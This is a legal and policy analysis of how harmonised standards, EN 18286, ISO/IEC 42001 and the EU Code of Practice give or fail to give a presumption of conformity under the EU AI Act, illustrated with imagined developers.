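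The word "published" is also ambiguous. CEN and CENELEC publish a standard at the fifth step, but the Commission cites it in the Official Journal only at the sixth, possibly many months later. If providers lost the right to rely on the Code at the fifth step, they would have neither the Code nor a presumption of conformity until the sixth. It makes more sense to read "published" as "cited in the Official Journal", because Article 40 ties the presumption to that citation. It would also make sense for the Code to remain available for any duty that a new standard didn't cover, although the Act does not say so.

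### The missing request

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with C(2025) 3871 in June 2025. The new decision concerns high-risk AI systems alone. It orders standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
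- quality management
- conformity assessment

These standards support Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which all concern high-risk systems. Some of the areas they cover, such as cybersecurity, sound useful for a frontier developer. But a standard for the cybersecurity of high-risk systems under Article 15 would not give a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirement for models under Article 55, even if the measures were the same.

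It is debatable whether the Commission is free to leave the gap open. Under Article 40(2), it "shall issue, without undue delay" standardisation requests covering all the requirements for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", requests covering the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission may read "as applicable" as letting it decide whether and when model standards are needed. A provider who wanted a standard could answer that the same words in Article 40(1) only match each set of duties to the right kind of product and give nobody discretion. That argument is reasonable, but it would be hard to say when a delay becomes "undue" in a field where good testing methods are still in dispute.

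The Commission appears to be waiting on purpose. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in the November MLex article *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission intended to test the Code of Practice first and to start on standards only after feedback from its use. Companies could therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

Delays to the standards for high-risk systems make that date plausible. JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline in the 2023 request, and then missed the 31 August deadline in the 2025 decision, which fell about ten weeks after the decision was adopted. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies responded in October 2025 with exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have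 the standards available in the last quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after the first request. At the same pace, a request for model standards made at the start of 2027 would produce texts in mid-2030, and the Commission would begin its final assessment only after that.

There is a good case for waiting. Frontier models change a lot in three and a half years, and a standard based on the evaluation methods of 2026 could still protect a developer using them in 2030, when they were outdated. Since the presumption moves the burden of proof to the Commission, a poor standard would do more damage than a poor guidance document. Waiting mainly burdens providers, who have to show compliance with broad duties, and probably most of all those that have not signed the Code. Bertuzzi also notes that changes in technology and regulation could make the eventual standards less relevant, which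 is a reason either to start soon or not to write them at all, depending on one's confidence in standards committees.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation in force since 27 July, does not close the gap. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems and amends Article 40(2) to require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the high-risk rules and other EU product laws at the same time. The new requirement refers only to Chapter III, which covers high-risk systems. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a request for standards under Chapter V, the chapter on general-purpose models.

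According to press reports that Pouget and colleagues summarise, the Commission considered postponing the high-risk duties partly because standards were delayed. The duties for general-purpose models, by contrast, took effect in August 2025, although nobody had requested standards for them.

### Why common specifications do not fill the gap

If standards are missing, Article 41 of the Act allows the European Commission to write common specifications itself, and models that conform to them would get the same presumption of conformity. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum and use the approval procedure that involves the member states.

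But it may do so only under certain conditions. The Commission must already have requested a harmonised standard for the duties in question. That request must then have gone wrong in one of four ways:

- No standards body accepted it.
- The standards missed the deadline.
- They did not sufficiently address fundamental rights.
- They did not comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must contain no citation covering those duties, and there must be no prospect of one within a reasonable period.

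The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, so it does not meet the first condition for adopting common specifications for them. It cannot treat its own inaction as a failure by the standards bodies. It would first have to request standards, set a deadline and see the attempt fail.

For high-risk systems, by contrast, the missed deadlines satisfy one of the four alternatives. Even so, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage and might fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance helps a company understand its duties, but following it gives the company no presumption of conformity.

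Common specifications would also be harder for companies to depart from than harmonised standards. A provider that chose another method would have to justify it and show that it met the duties at least as well as the specifications would. The Commission would have to repeal the specifications once it cited a harmonised standard for the same duties.

### When a standard becomes part of EU law

The presumption gives legal effect to a privately written text, so the courts have had to decide what legal status that text has. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost €1.5 million. The Irish High Court found that the rock contained pyrite and did not meet the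 Irish version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret such a standard and whether the presumption applied in a contract dispute.

The Court held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only once the Commission published its reference. The Court reached this conclusion even though a company could prove compliance by other means.

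In the contract dispute, the Court held that the presumption did not require a national court to presume that the rock was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law, because the presumption's purpose was to let construction products circulate freely in the EU. The buyer could also use test methods other than those in the standard to try to prove that the rock was defective.

The reasoning in the case probably applies to contracts for AI too, even though the case concerned a construction directive and the AI Act has wider aims than free movement. Article 40 only presumes conformity with duties in the Act. If a model provider one day obtains the presumption and a customer sues because a model did not perform as promised, the provider should not rely on Article 40 as a defence.

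Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. In 2024 the Court ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards were part of the law and people should have free access to the law.

The judgment's effect on the business of selling standards is still in dispute. Euronews (2024) reported that CEN and CENELEC maintained that the judgment left their copyright intact and that access to a document does not include a right to reproduce it. The applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System". The standards bodies are right that the law distinguishes reading from copying, but it is difficult to charge much for a text that anyone can get free from the Commission.

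The rulings also make it more important who writes the standards. The Ombudsman's letter followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that outsiders could not see who its experts worked for. The Commission had earlier told the group that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the standards bodies produced them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and reported that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission has no official figures of its own, and the members' list does not give professional affiliations.

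The legal effect of an ISO text adopted in Europe depends almost entirely on its citation in the Official Journal. CEN's approval of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 took it only as far as the fifth step. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited there, and that the 2024 ruling on access does not apply before then. On that view, the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which has not been cited, is not EU law, and the standards bodies can keep charging for it.

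If JTC 21 built an ISO text into a harmonised standard and the Commission cited that standard, the ISO wording would become part of EU law too, and the public could ask to see it. ISO and IEC are resisting this, and in December 2024 they asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision granting access to some of their standards. They argued, among other things, that the Commission had not assessed the effect on international relations (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025).

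On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice extended free access to ISO standards that an EU law refers to directly, and made the EU responsible for the costs (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*). The case concerned ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions, which the EU's tobacco directive refers to, according to IBF Solutions. The AI Act contains no such reference to ISO/IEC 42001. Its Article 40(3) only requires participants in standardisation to take into account existing international standards that are consistent with EU values and rights, so the tobacco ruling is unlikely to make ISO/IEC 42001 free.

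### A certificate holder claims the presumption

Alder, the imagined developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its chat service, also offers its newest model in the EU, where the model falls into the systemic-risk category. Alder has extended the certificate to cover model training and had itself audited against the standard's European edition. It now writes to the AI Office to claim a presumption of conformity with Articles 53 and 55. The claim must pass five tests under Article 40(1).

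1. Is the product a high-risk AI system or a general-purpose AI model? Yes, it is a general-purpose model.

2. Does it conform to the standard? Here Alder has a decent case. The AI Office could object that the certificate is about Alder's management system, while Article 40(1) speaks of models that conform. But the duties in Chapter V fall on providers, and Article 53(4) grants the presumption to "providers", so a standard about how a company works could in principle qualify. The certificate is evidence of conformity. Alder would not strictly need one, since Article 40 asks for conformity and not for certification.

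3. Is the standard harmonised? No. The Commission has not requested any standard for Chapter V, and it has rejected ISO/IEC 42001 even for the quality management duty on high-risk systems. CEN's approval made the text European but not harmonised.

4. Has the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal? No, and this is enough to defeat the claim. Alder can do nothing about it, however thorough its auditors were.

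5. Does the standard cover the duties? Hardly. It has no Annex Z that links its clauses to Chapter V, and it contains nothing like the public summary of training content. The closest match is between clause 6, on assessing and treating risks, and the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But clause 6 lets Alder set its own criteria, so Alder could conform to the standard while accepting a risk that the Act requires it to mitigate.

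Suppose Alder also sells a tool for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk system, and adopts EN 18286, the European quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC completed in July 2026. Once cited, the standard could give Alder a presumption of conformity for the tool with Article 17, the quality management duty. That presumption would not cover the underlying model, because Article 17 is one of the rules for high-risk systems.

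The certificate still has some use for Alder. It can submit its audit reports, risk assessments and management decisions as part of its "alternative adequate means of compliance", or use them to support its statements under the Code of Practice. The Commission will decide how much weight to give them. If it finds the evidence on systemic risk insufficient, Alder has to produce more.

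## The European quality management standard and its split from ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286 is the first standard to provide a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. Alder can now use it for the tool that ranks job applicants.

JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286, because the Commission had concluded that a company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 without meeting the Act's requirements. The work took years, and ISO/IEC 42001 was available for most of that time.

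### Two meanings of risk

Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. The European Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover that duty and ruled it unsuitable. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said this was because the two texts have "foundational differences" in how they understand risk and set different overall objectives for the management system.

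The definitions support the first reason. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so it excludes the good outcomes that ISO's definition includes.

Suppose Alder discovers that its ranking tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment history, many of whom were ill or raising children. Alder expects few complaints, and the tool sells well. ISO/IEC 42001 requires Alder's risk assessment to consider consequences for individuals, but Alder sets its own risk criteria and could let good sales outweigh a modest harm to applicants. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires Alder to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. Alder still decides what is acceptable, at least until an authority reviews the decision, but it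 must decide based on the harm to applicants and can't weigh sales against it.

ISO/IEC 42001 allows a safety definition of risk but doesn't require one. A careful company could therefore run its system in a way that satisfies Article 17, but a careless company could conform to the standard without doing so. If conformity with the standard created a presumption of compliance, authorities would have to presume that both companies complied, so the standard is unsuitable as a basis for that presumption.

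The two standards also have different objectives. The scope of ISO/IEC 42001 is to help an organisation act responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", and its introduction calls adopting the system a strategic decision. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public enquiry draft of EN 18286, instead says that quality "can be understood as compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the Act places on providers. This meaning suits a regulator's needs, but it is odd for anyone used to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which is largely about satisfying customers.

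### From the organisation to the individual system

Because a company chooses the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 system, Alder could hold a valid certificate that leaves out its hiring tool. Article 17 applies to the provider of a high-risk system and requires procedures that cover that system from design through testing to monitoring after sale. The draft of EN 18286 also has a clause on setting the scope, but that clause follows one on identifying the regulatory requirements. A provider that left a high-risk system out of scope would have no quality management system for it under the Act.

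The table matches some of the duties in Article 17(1) with clauses of the draft, based on the draft's headings, and with the nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001.

| Duty in Article 17(1) | Enquiry draft of EN 18286 | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 | Clause 4, on the organisation's context; no separate compliance strategy |
| Design, testing and validation | 8.3 and 8.4 | Life cycle controls in Annex A, which a company may omit with reasons |
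| Data management | 8.5 | Data controls in Annex A, on the same terms |
| Risk management for the system | 8.1 | 6.1.2 and 6.1.3, against the company's own criteria |
| Monitoring after the system is on the market | 9.4 | 9.1, on monitoring in general |
| Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | No duty to report to an authority by a deadline |
| Resources | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Roles and responsibilities | 5.3 | 5.3 |

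ISO/IEC 42001 certification helps most with the last two rows. A company that has assigned roles, trained staff and kept records under one standard can reuse much of that work for the other. The gaps are in the rows about the product and the authorities.

The draft also separates two kinds of risk that ISO/IEC 42001 covers together in clause 6.1, "Actions to address risks and opportunities". The draft's own clause 6.1 covers risks to the functioning of the quality management system, such as a key reviewer leaving. Its clause 8.1, in the chapter on making the product, covers the risks that an AI system poses.

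### The draft standard on risk management

Article 17 requires quality management to include a risk management system, and Article 9 specifies what that system must do. JTC 21 is drafting a separate standard for Article 9, EN 18228. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, has the same problem as ISO/IEC 42001 and an additional one.

ISO/IEC 23894 defines risk relative to the organisation's own objectives. If a company's objective is market share, a product launch that might fail is a risk in the same sense as a product that might injure someone. To be cited for Article 9, EN 18228 has to start from harm to people instead. It must consider how that harm could occur when the system is used for its intended purpose or misused in foreseeable ways, throughout the system's life.

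Another problem is that ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance. According to the Commission's reply, the checklist for its final review includes the criteria that a harmonised standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and that its tests should be reproducible. Adaptable guidance would fail the first criterion. Adding the Act's definition of risk to ISO/IEC 23894 would not solve this, because providers would still have no definite requirements to conform to.

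Testable requirements are harder to write for EN 18228 than for EN 18286. It is fairly easy to write a testable requirement that a company keep a procedure for reporting incidents, but much harder to write one that defines when a risk of discrimination is low enough. If the standard let providers set their own criteria for this, it would have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001.

### What EN 18286 contains

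According to iTeh Standards' sales listing, *Artificial intelligence*, the finished standard is mainly for organisations in any sector that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is also for companies that only use AI.

The enquiry draft has seven clauses of requirements, numbered 4 to 10 like those of ISO/IEC 42001, but clauses with the same number do not always cover the same subject. Performance evaluation is clause 9 in the international standard and clause 10 in the draft. Clause 8 is "Operation" in the international standard and "Product realization" in the draft, a heading that medical device makers will know from ISO 13485, their quality standard. The draft recommends that these companies build its requirements into their existing processes, so they do not need a second system.

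Several annexes deal with how the standard relates to other texts:

- Annex B covers the other harmonised standards and how to select technical specifications.
- Annex C lists correspondences with ISO 9001.
- Annex D does the same for ISO/IEC 42001.
- Annex ZA links the standard to the Act's requirements.

Annex D is one page long and informative, which in standards language means that it contains no requirements. A correspondence between two clauses also doesn't make them equivalent. A company can use the annex to plan a move from one standard to the other, but not as proof to an authority that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers Article 17.

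Annex ZA is the annex that matters legally. A provider should probably read it first, because where an entry is marked "Not covered", conforming to the standard creates no presumption of conformity on that point.

Annex A gives procedures for consulting people whose fundamental rights a system could affect and for estimating the effect on them. This annex is informative too, so its procedures are advice. That seems a little weak for a standard whose main advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 is supposed to be its attention to rights, although according to the introduction, the main text contains explicit requirements on such risks.

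Under Article 17(1), a provider of high-risk AI systems must record in its quality management system which technical specifications, including standards, it will apply. It may choose not to apply the relevant harmonised standards in full, but it must then set out how it will meet the requirements instead. This resembles California's disclosure duty, except that the provider keeps the explanation in its own files and gives it to any authority that asks, and the explanation must describe an alternative that works.

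### From enquiry to citation

The draft went to enquiry in October 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen that November. The standard was approved in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed from the beginning, and that the citation was expected later that year.

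The citation came three months later. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and gives 14 October as the day the standard became applicable. The citation also shows that at least one standard on how a company works could pass a review designed for products, which had been in doubt.

EN 18286 has changed little so far because the duty it supports has not begun, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". The AI Act was originally due to apply most high-risk duties, which cover uses on the Act's own list such as recruitment, from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August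 2028. Its second recital attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national authorities.

Under the Omnibus, the Commission must now request joint documents that cover both the high-risk rules and other EU product laws. Recital 21 says these documents should build on standards already cited under both. EN 18286 is the obvious starting point on the AI side, so parts of it may reappear in documents for machinery or medical devices. Small and medium-sized companies may also now set up a simplified quality management system, which the Act had allowed only for the very smallest firms.

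EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about three years and five months after the Commission's first request, which was late by the Act's timetable but quick for a European standard. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. That might eventually make it easier to use international AI standards in EU law, but it wouldn't resolve a mismatch like the one over risk.

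### The other European standard

The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 went to enquiry on 20 November 2025, about a month after the draft of EN 18286. The same JTC 21 working group handled both. CEN has since approved both, so Europe now has two standards for managing AI.

A buyer could easily confuse EN 18286 with EN ISO/IEC 42001, because both come from CEN and CENELEC, carry the letters EN and describe a management system for AI. But only EN 18286 was written at the Commission's request and is cited in the Official Journal, so it alone gives a presumption of conformity.

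Adoption still has some practical value. A public buyer in Poland or Portugal can refer to ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, and companies that work in several countries have one text to follow. A provider can also use it alongside EN 18286, for instance to manage AI systems that the Act does not class as high-risk.

CEN adopts ISO standards under the Vienna Agreement of 1991. The two bodies share information and can agree that one will lead a project while both vote on the result. The European Commission explains that European standards may refer to international standards or adopt them in full. IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement. The Vienna Agreement makes adoption easy, but it doesn't oblige CEN to rely on adoption alone when EU law requires something else.

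World trade law puts stronger pressure on standards bodies to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade includes a code of good practice for these bodies. A body that has accepted the code must base its own standards on existing international ones, or the relevant parts of them, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because they give too little protection. Governments have a similar obligation when they write compulsory technical regulations.

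The Commission's objections to ISO/IEC 42001 fit the exception quite well. If a company can conform to the standard while accepting a harm that the Act requires it to reduce, the standard's level of protection is insufficient for the Act's purpose. A trading partner's best answer would be that, under the words "relevant parts", JTC 21 could have kept ISO/IEC 42001 as the base and added European clauses on risk, incident reporting and market monitoring, which would have spared foreign companies a second management system. JTC 21 could reply that it used the parts that fit, since EN 18286 shares a good deal with the international text. It is also unclear how far the agreement applies, because it covers goods and not services, and companies sell much of their AI as a service.

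### When a frontier developer needs EN 18286

EN 18286 is irrelevant to a developer's duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. A company that offers a model in the EU only through an API would not need to use the standard, however capable the model is.

That changes when the developer sells a product for a high-risk use under its own name, as Alder does. From December 2027, it will need a quality management system for that product. Without one, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

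Alder doesn't need a certificate for its quality management system. For most uses on the Act's list, including recruitment, the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. Certification could still help reassure customers, or an authority that doubted the declaration. The presumption covers only the duty to have a quality management system. It doesn't help Alder prove that the ranking tool is accurate or that people can oversee it, which fall under other articles and standards.

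Birch sells only a general chat assistant. If an employer buys it and turns it into a system for ranking applicants, Article 25 generally makes the employer the provider, so the employer takes on the quality management duty. Birch must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Birch's terms of use could therefore affect its obligations more than any management standard does.

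Developers may also encounter EN 18286 through their customers. A software company that builds a hiring product on Birch's model needs its own quality management system, and the draft standard has a clause on the supply chain. To satisfy that clause, the company will probably ask Birch about testing, changes to the model and incident reports. These requests do not oblige Birch to adopt EN 18286, but organising its records to follow the standard may be less work than answering every customer separately. Birch could answer some of the questions with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

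The Omnibus makes it more likely that Alder would have to explain the model and the hiring tool to the same authority. Recital 31 gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. There are exceptions, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor.

### Who wrote the standard

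Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, the public can ask for its text, but it is much harder to find out who drafted which clause. Corporate Europe Observatory complained partly about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), based on interviews with more than ten people active in the work, describes independent experts and civil society as outnumbered and underfunded. The organisation wanted the Commission to impose rules like those for its own expert groups, which would make experts' affiliations public, require consultants to name their clients, and let outsiders read minutes and working documents.

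The Commission rejected this in its reply of February 2026. It argued that a rule like the one requiring members of its expert groups to declare that they have no conflict of interest would exclude the companies that provide AI systems, along with their expertise. It also argued that the court ruling that opened up harmonised standards does not cover agendas and minutes, because they are not law, and that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Under a code of conduct, participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes may not disclose other participants' identity or affiliation without consent.

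The point about conflicts of interest is a good argument against copying the expert-group rules in full, but not against publishing affiliations. An engineer from Alder could sit on the committee and contribute everything she knows, with her employer named beside her on a public list.

The Commission had a better case on the balance of interests than the complaint suggests. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. EU grants pay for much of this. But a committee seat is less useful to a group that can't afford to send someone to every meeting, and the Commission acknowledged that organisations like these still struggle with the length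 and cost of the process.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was initially dissatisfied with the level of transparency. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

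The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The headline two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), reflected this encouragement but left out the finding of no maladministration.

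The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission. If the working papers stay closed, a provider and an authority that disagree about a clause of EN 18286 will have the text and its annexes, but no public record of why the drafters chose that wording or what they rejected.

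## The EU Code of Practice and its permission to rely on standards

No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models, so most large developers use the Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for those models. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office wrote the Code, with comments from hundreds of people in industry, academia and civil society. The final version dates from 10 July 2025.

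The Code's safety and security chapter allows developers to rely on international standards, but with heavy qualifications. It also requires them to report on standards when they describe their security. Neither passage mentions ISO/IEC 42001 or any other ISO standard.

### What following the Code proves

Signing the Code is voluntary. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found that the Code adequately covers the Act's duties for model providers. Signatories still have to show that they follow the Code.

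The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company had carried out every measure and still find that it had breached the Act.

Some commentators overstate the Code's legal force. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that compliance with it provides a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Code's legal effect correctly, and adds that the Digital Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" in the EU, on the reasoning that codes have limited legal effect.

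Signing the Code still has advantages. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission said that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the Code, so signatories know roughly which questions to expect.

### Where the Code mentions standards

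The word "standard" appears six times in the safety and security chapter, and in three of them it means only a level of quality. The glossary calls scientific rigour "the quality standard for model evaluations". Appendix 4.1 asks companies to protect wireless networks to the same standard as wired ones, and Appendix 4.3 uses the same phrase about automated reviews of software.

A fourth use, in the glossary entry on reproducibility, does concern technical documents. A developer may show that others could repeat its tests, for example by using "technical model evaluation standards". These would be standards for testing models, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. Developers don't yet agree on testing methods, even for some of the most serious risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are difficult to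 compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

The remaining two uses are in recital (d), which permits reliance on standards, and Measure 7.3, which requires reporting on them. The chapter identifies one standard by number, "802.1x authentication", but does not call it a standard. It is an IEEE specification for controlling who can join a network.

The other two chapters differ in how firmly they refer to standards. The transparency chapter, reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), says signatories are "encouraged to follow the established protocols and technical standards" when they look after their documentation, but ignoring this has no consequence. The copyright chapter is much firmer, and the drafters were evidently able to name a standard there when they wanted companies to follow one. Signatories commit to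 using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell crawlers what to leave alone, as specified in a numbered document of the Internet Engineering Task Force.

### The permission in recital (d)

In a paragraph about how the chapter fits with existing laws, recital (d) states that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions. The recital doesn't list any standards, require a certificate or specify who decides whether a standard covers a provision. In practice the AI Office will decide, since it assesses compliance.

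It is also unclear what "rely" means. It could mean that a company that conforms to a standard has met whatever measures the standard covers, or only that its conformity is evidence that it has met them. The first reading has some support, because "to the extent" echoes Article 40 of the Act, under which conformity with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

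The modest reading is more convincing, though. Measure 8.1, on responsibilities within the company, states that it "is presumed to be fulfilled" when certain arrangements are in place, and recital (d) has no such wording. "May be able to" is also an odd way to grant a right. Finally, recital (i) requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so a certificate that left a risk unaddressed would be weak evidence of compliance.

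ISO/IEC 42001 covers the chapter's ten commitments quite unevenly. It helps with documentation, with assigning responsibilities and with the regular review of the company's safety and security framework, the document in which a signatory sets out how it manages systemic risk. On the risks themselves the two texts follow a similar sequence, in which the company identifies risks, analyses them and decides which are acceptable. But the Code fixes much of the content:

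- Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
- For each of these it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
- It must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.
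- It may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

A company could leave out all four items and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, and the standard has nothing similar.

The Code shares a weakness with the standard, because both let developers write their own acceptance criteria. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria and that nobody requires providers to disclose that these criteria are choices they made. This slightly overstates the problem for signatories, who have to justify their criteria to the AI Office. But the paper is right that two companies can set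 different criteria, and the AI Office has no common measure for comparing them.

The preamble of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, described the Code as a possible "bridge" until the EU adopted harmonised standards for these models. The preamble of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, kept this description and added "emerging standards" to the developments that might lead to an update. Neither preamble let signatories rely on international standards in the meantime. The final chapter does so in recital (d), but it no longer mentions harmonised standards or a bridge. This makes the final wording slightly more useful to a company that already has an ISO certificate, but less useful to one hoping that a European standard will eventually replace the Code. The Act itself still provides for such a replacement.

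### Reporting on security standards

Measure 7.3 requires each signatory to give the AI Office a report on its model by the time it puts the model on the market. Under point (3)(c), the report must explain how the company's security measures achieve its security goal, "including the extent to which they align" with international standards or other relevant guidance. The point cites RAND's report on securing model weights as an example.

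The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, so a signatory can't treat the item as an optional example and leave it out. However, the "or" lets a developer discuss only RAND's report and never mention ISO. Since the duty is to describe the "extent" of alignment, a truthful answer could also be that there is none.

This resembles California's disclosure duty, but the report goes to a regulator that can ask follow-up questions, and it describes security measures the company has already put in place. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

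A company's security goal specifies the attackers it aims to withstand. These must include insiders and outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. RAND's report also grades security by the strength of the attacker, so it suits this approach well. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, lets a company assess its own risks and choose its controls accordingly. Certification shows that the company manages security methodically, but not which attackers it could stop.

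Appendix 4 is also more specific than a certificate. It calls for a registry of every device that stores model weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a check at least every six months on who and what can access the weights. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 might do all of this or very little of it. Measure 6.2 accepts other controls if they achieve the same objectives, but the company must justify the substitution in its report. An ISO standard is probably most useful under the Code for this justification, because a company that chose its controls under ISO/IEC 27001 will have its reasons on file.

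Suppose Alder, the imagined developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, is also certified to ISO/IEC 27001 and presents the certification audit as the external security review that Appendix 4.5 calls for. Measure 7.4 would then require Alder to hand over any available report of that review, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. Companies are less willing to share an auditor's findings than the certificate itself.

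### Whether a standard can be "state of the art"

The Code often calls for measures that are "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what providers of systemic-risk models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

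Standards bodies define "state of the art" differently. ISO/IEC Guide 2, their common vocabulary, ties it to the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A good standard tends to fit that definition because a committee spends years consolidating what its members agree on. For the same reason, it is rarely at the forefront. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is now three years old, and few people would call it the frontier of AI governance.

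ISO/IEC 42001 may not count as best practice in the Code's sense because, under its glossary, only acceptance among providers of systemic-risk models counts. The standard would qualify if those providers came to regard it as the best way to organise their risk management. Neither publication by ISO nor adoption by thousands of other software companies would be enough.

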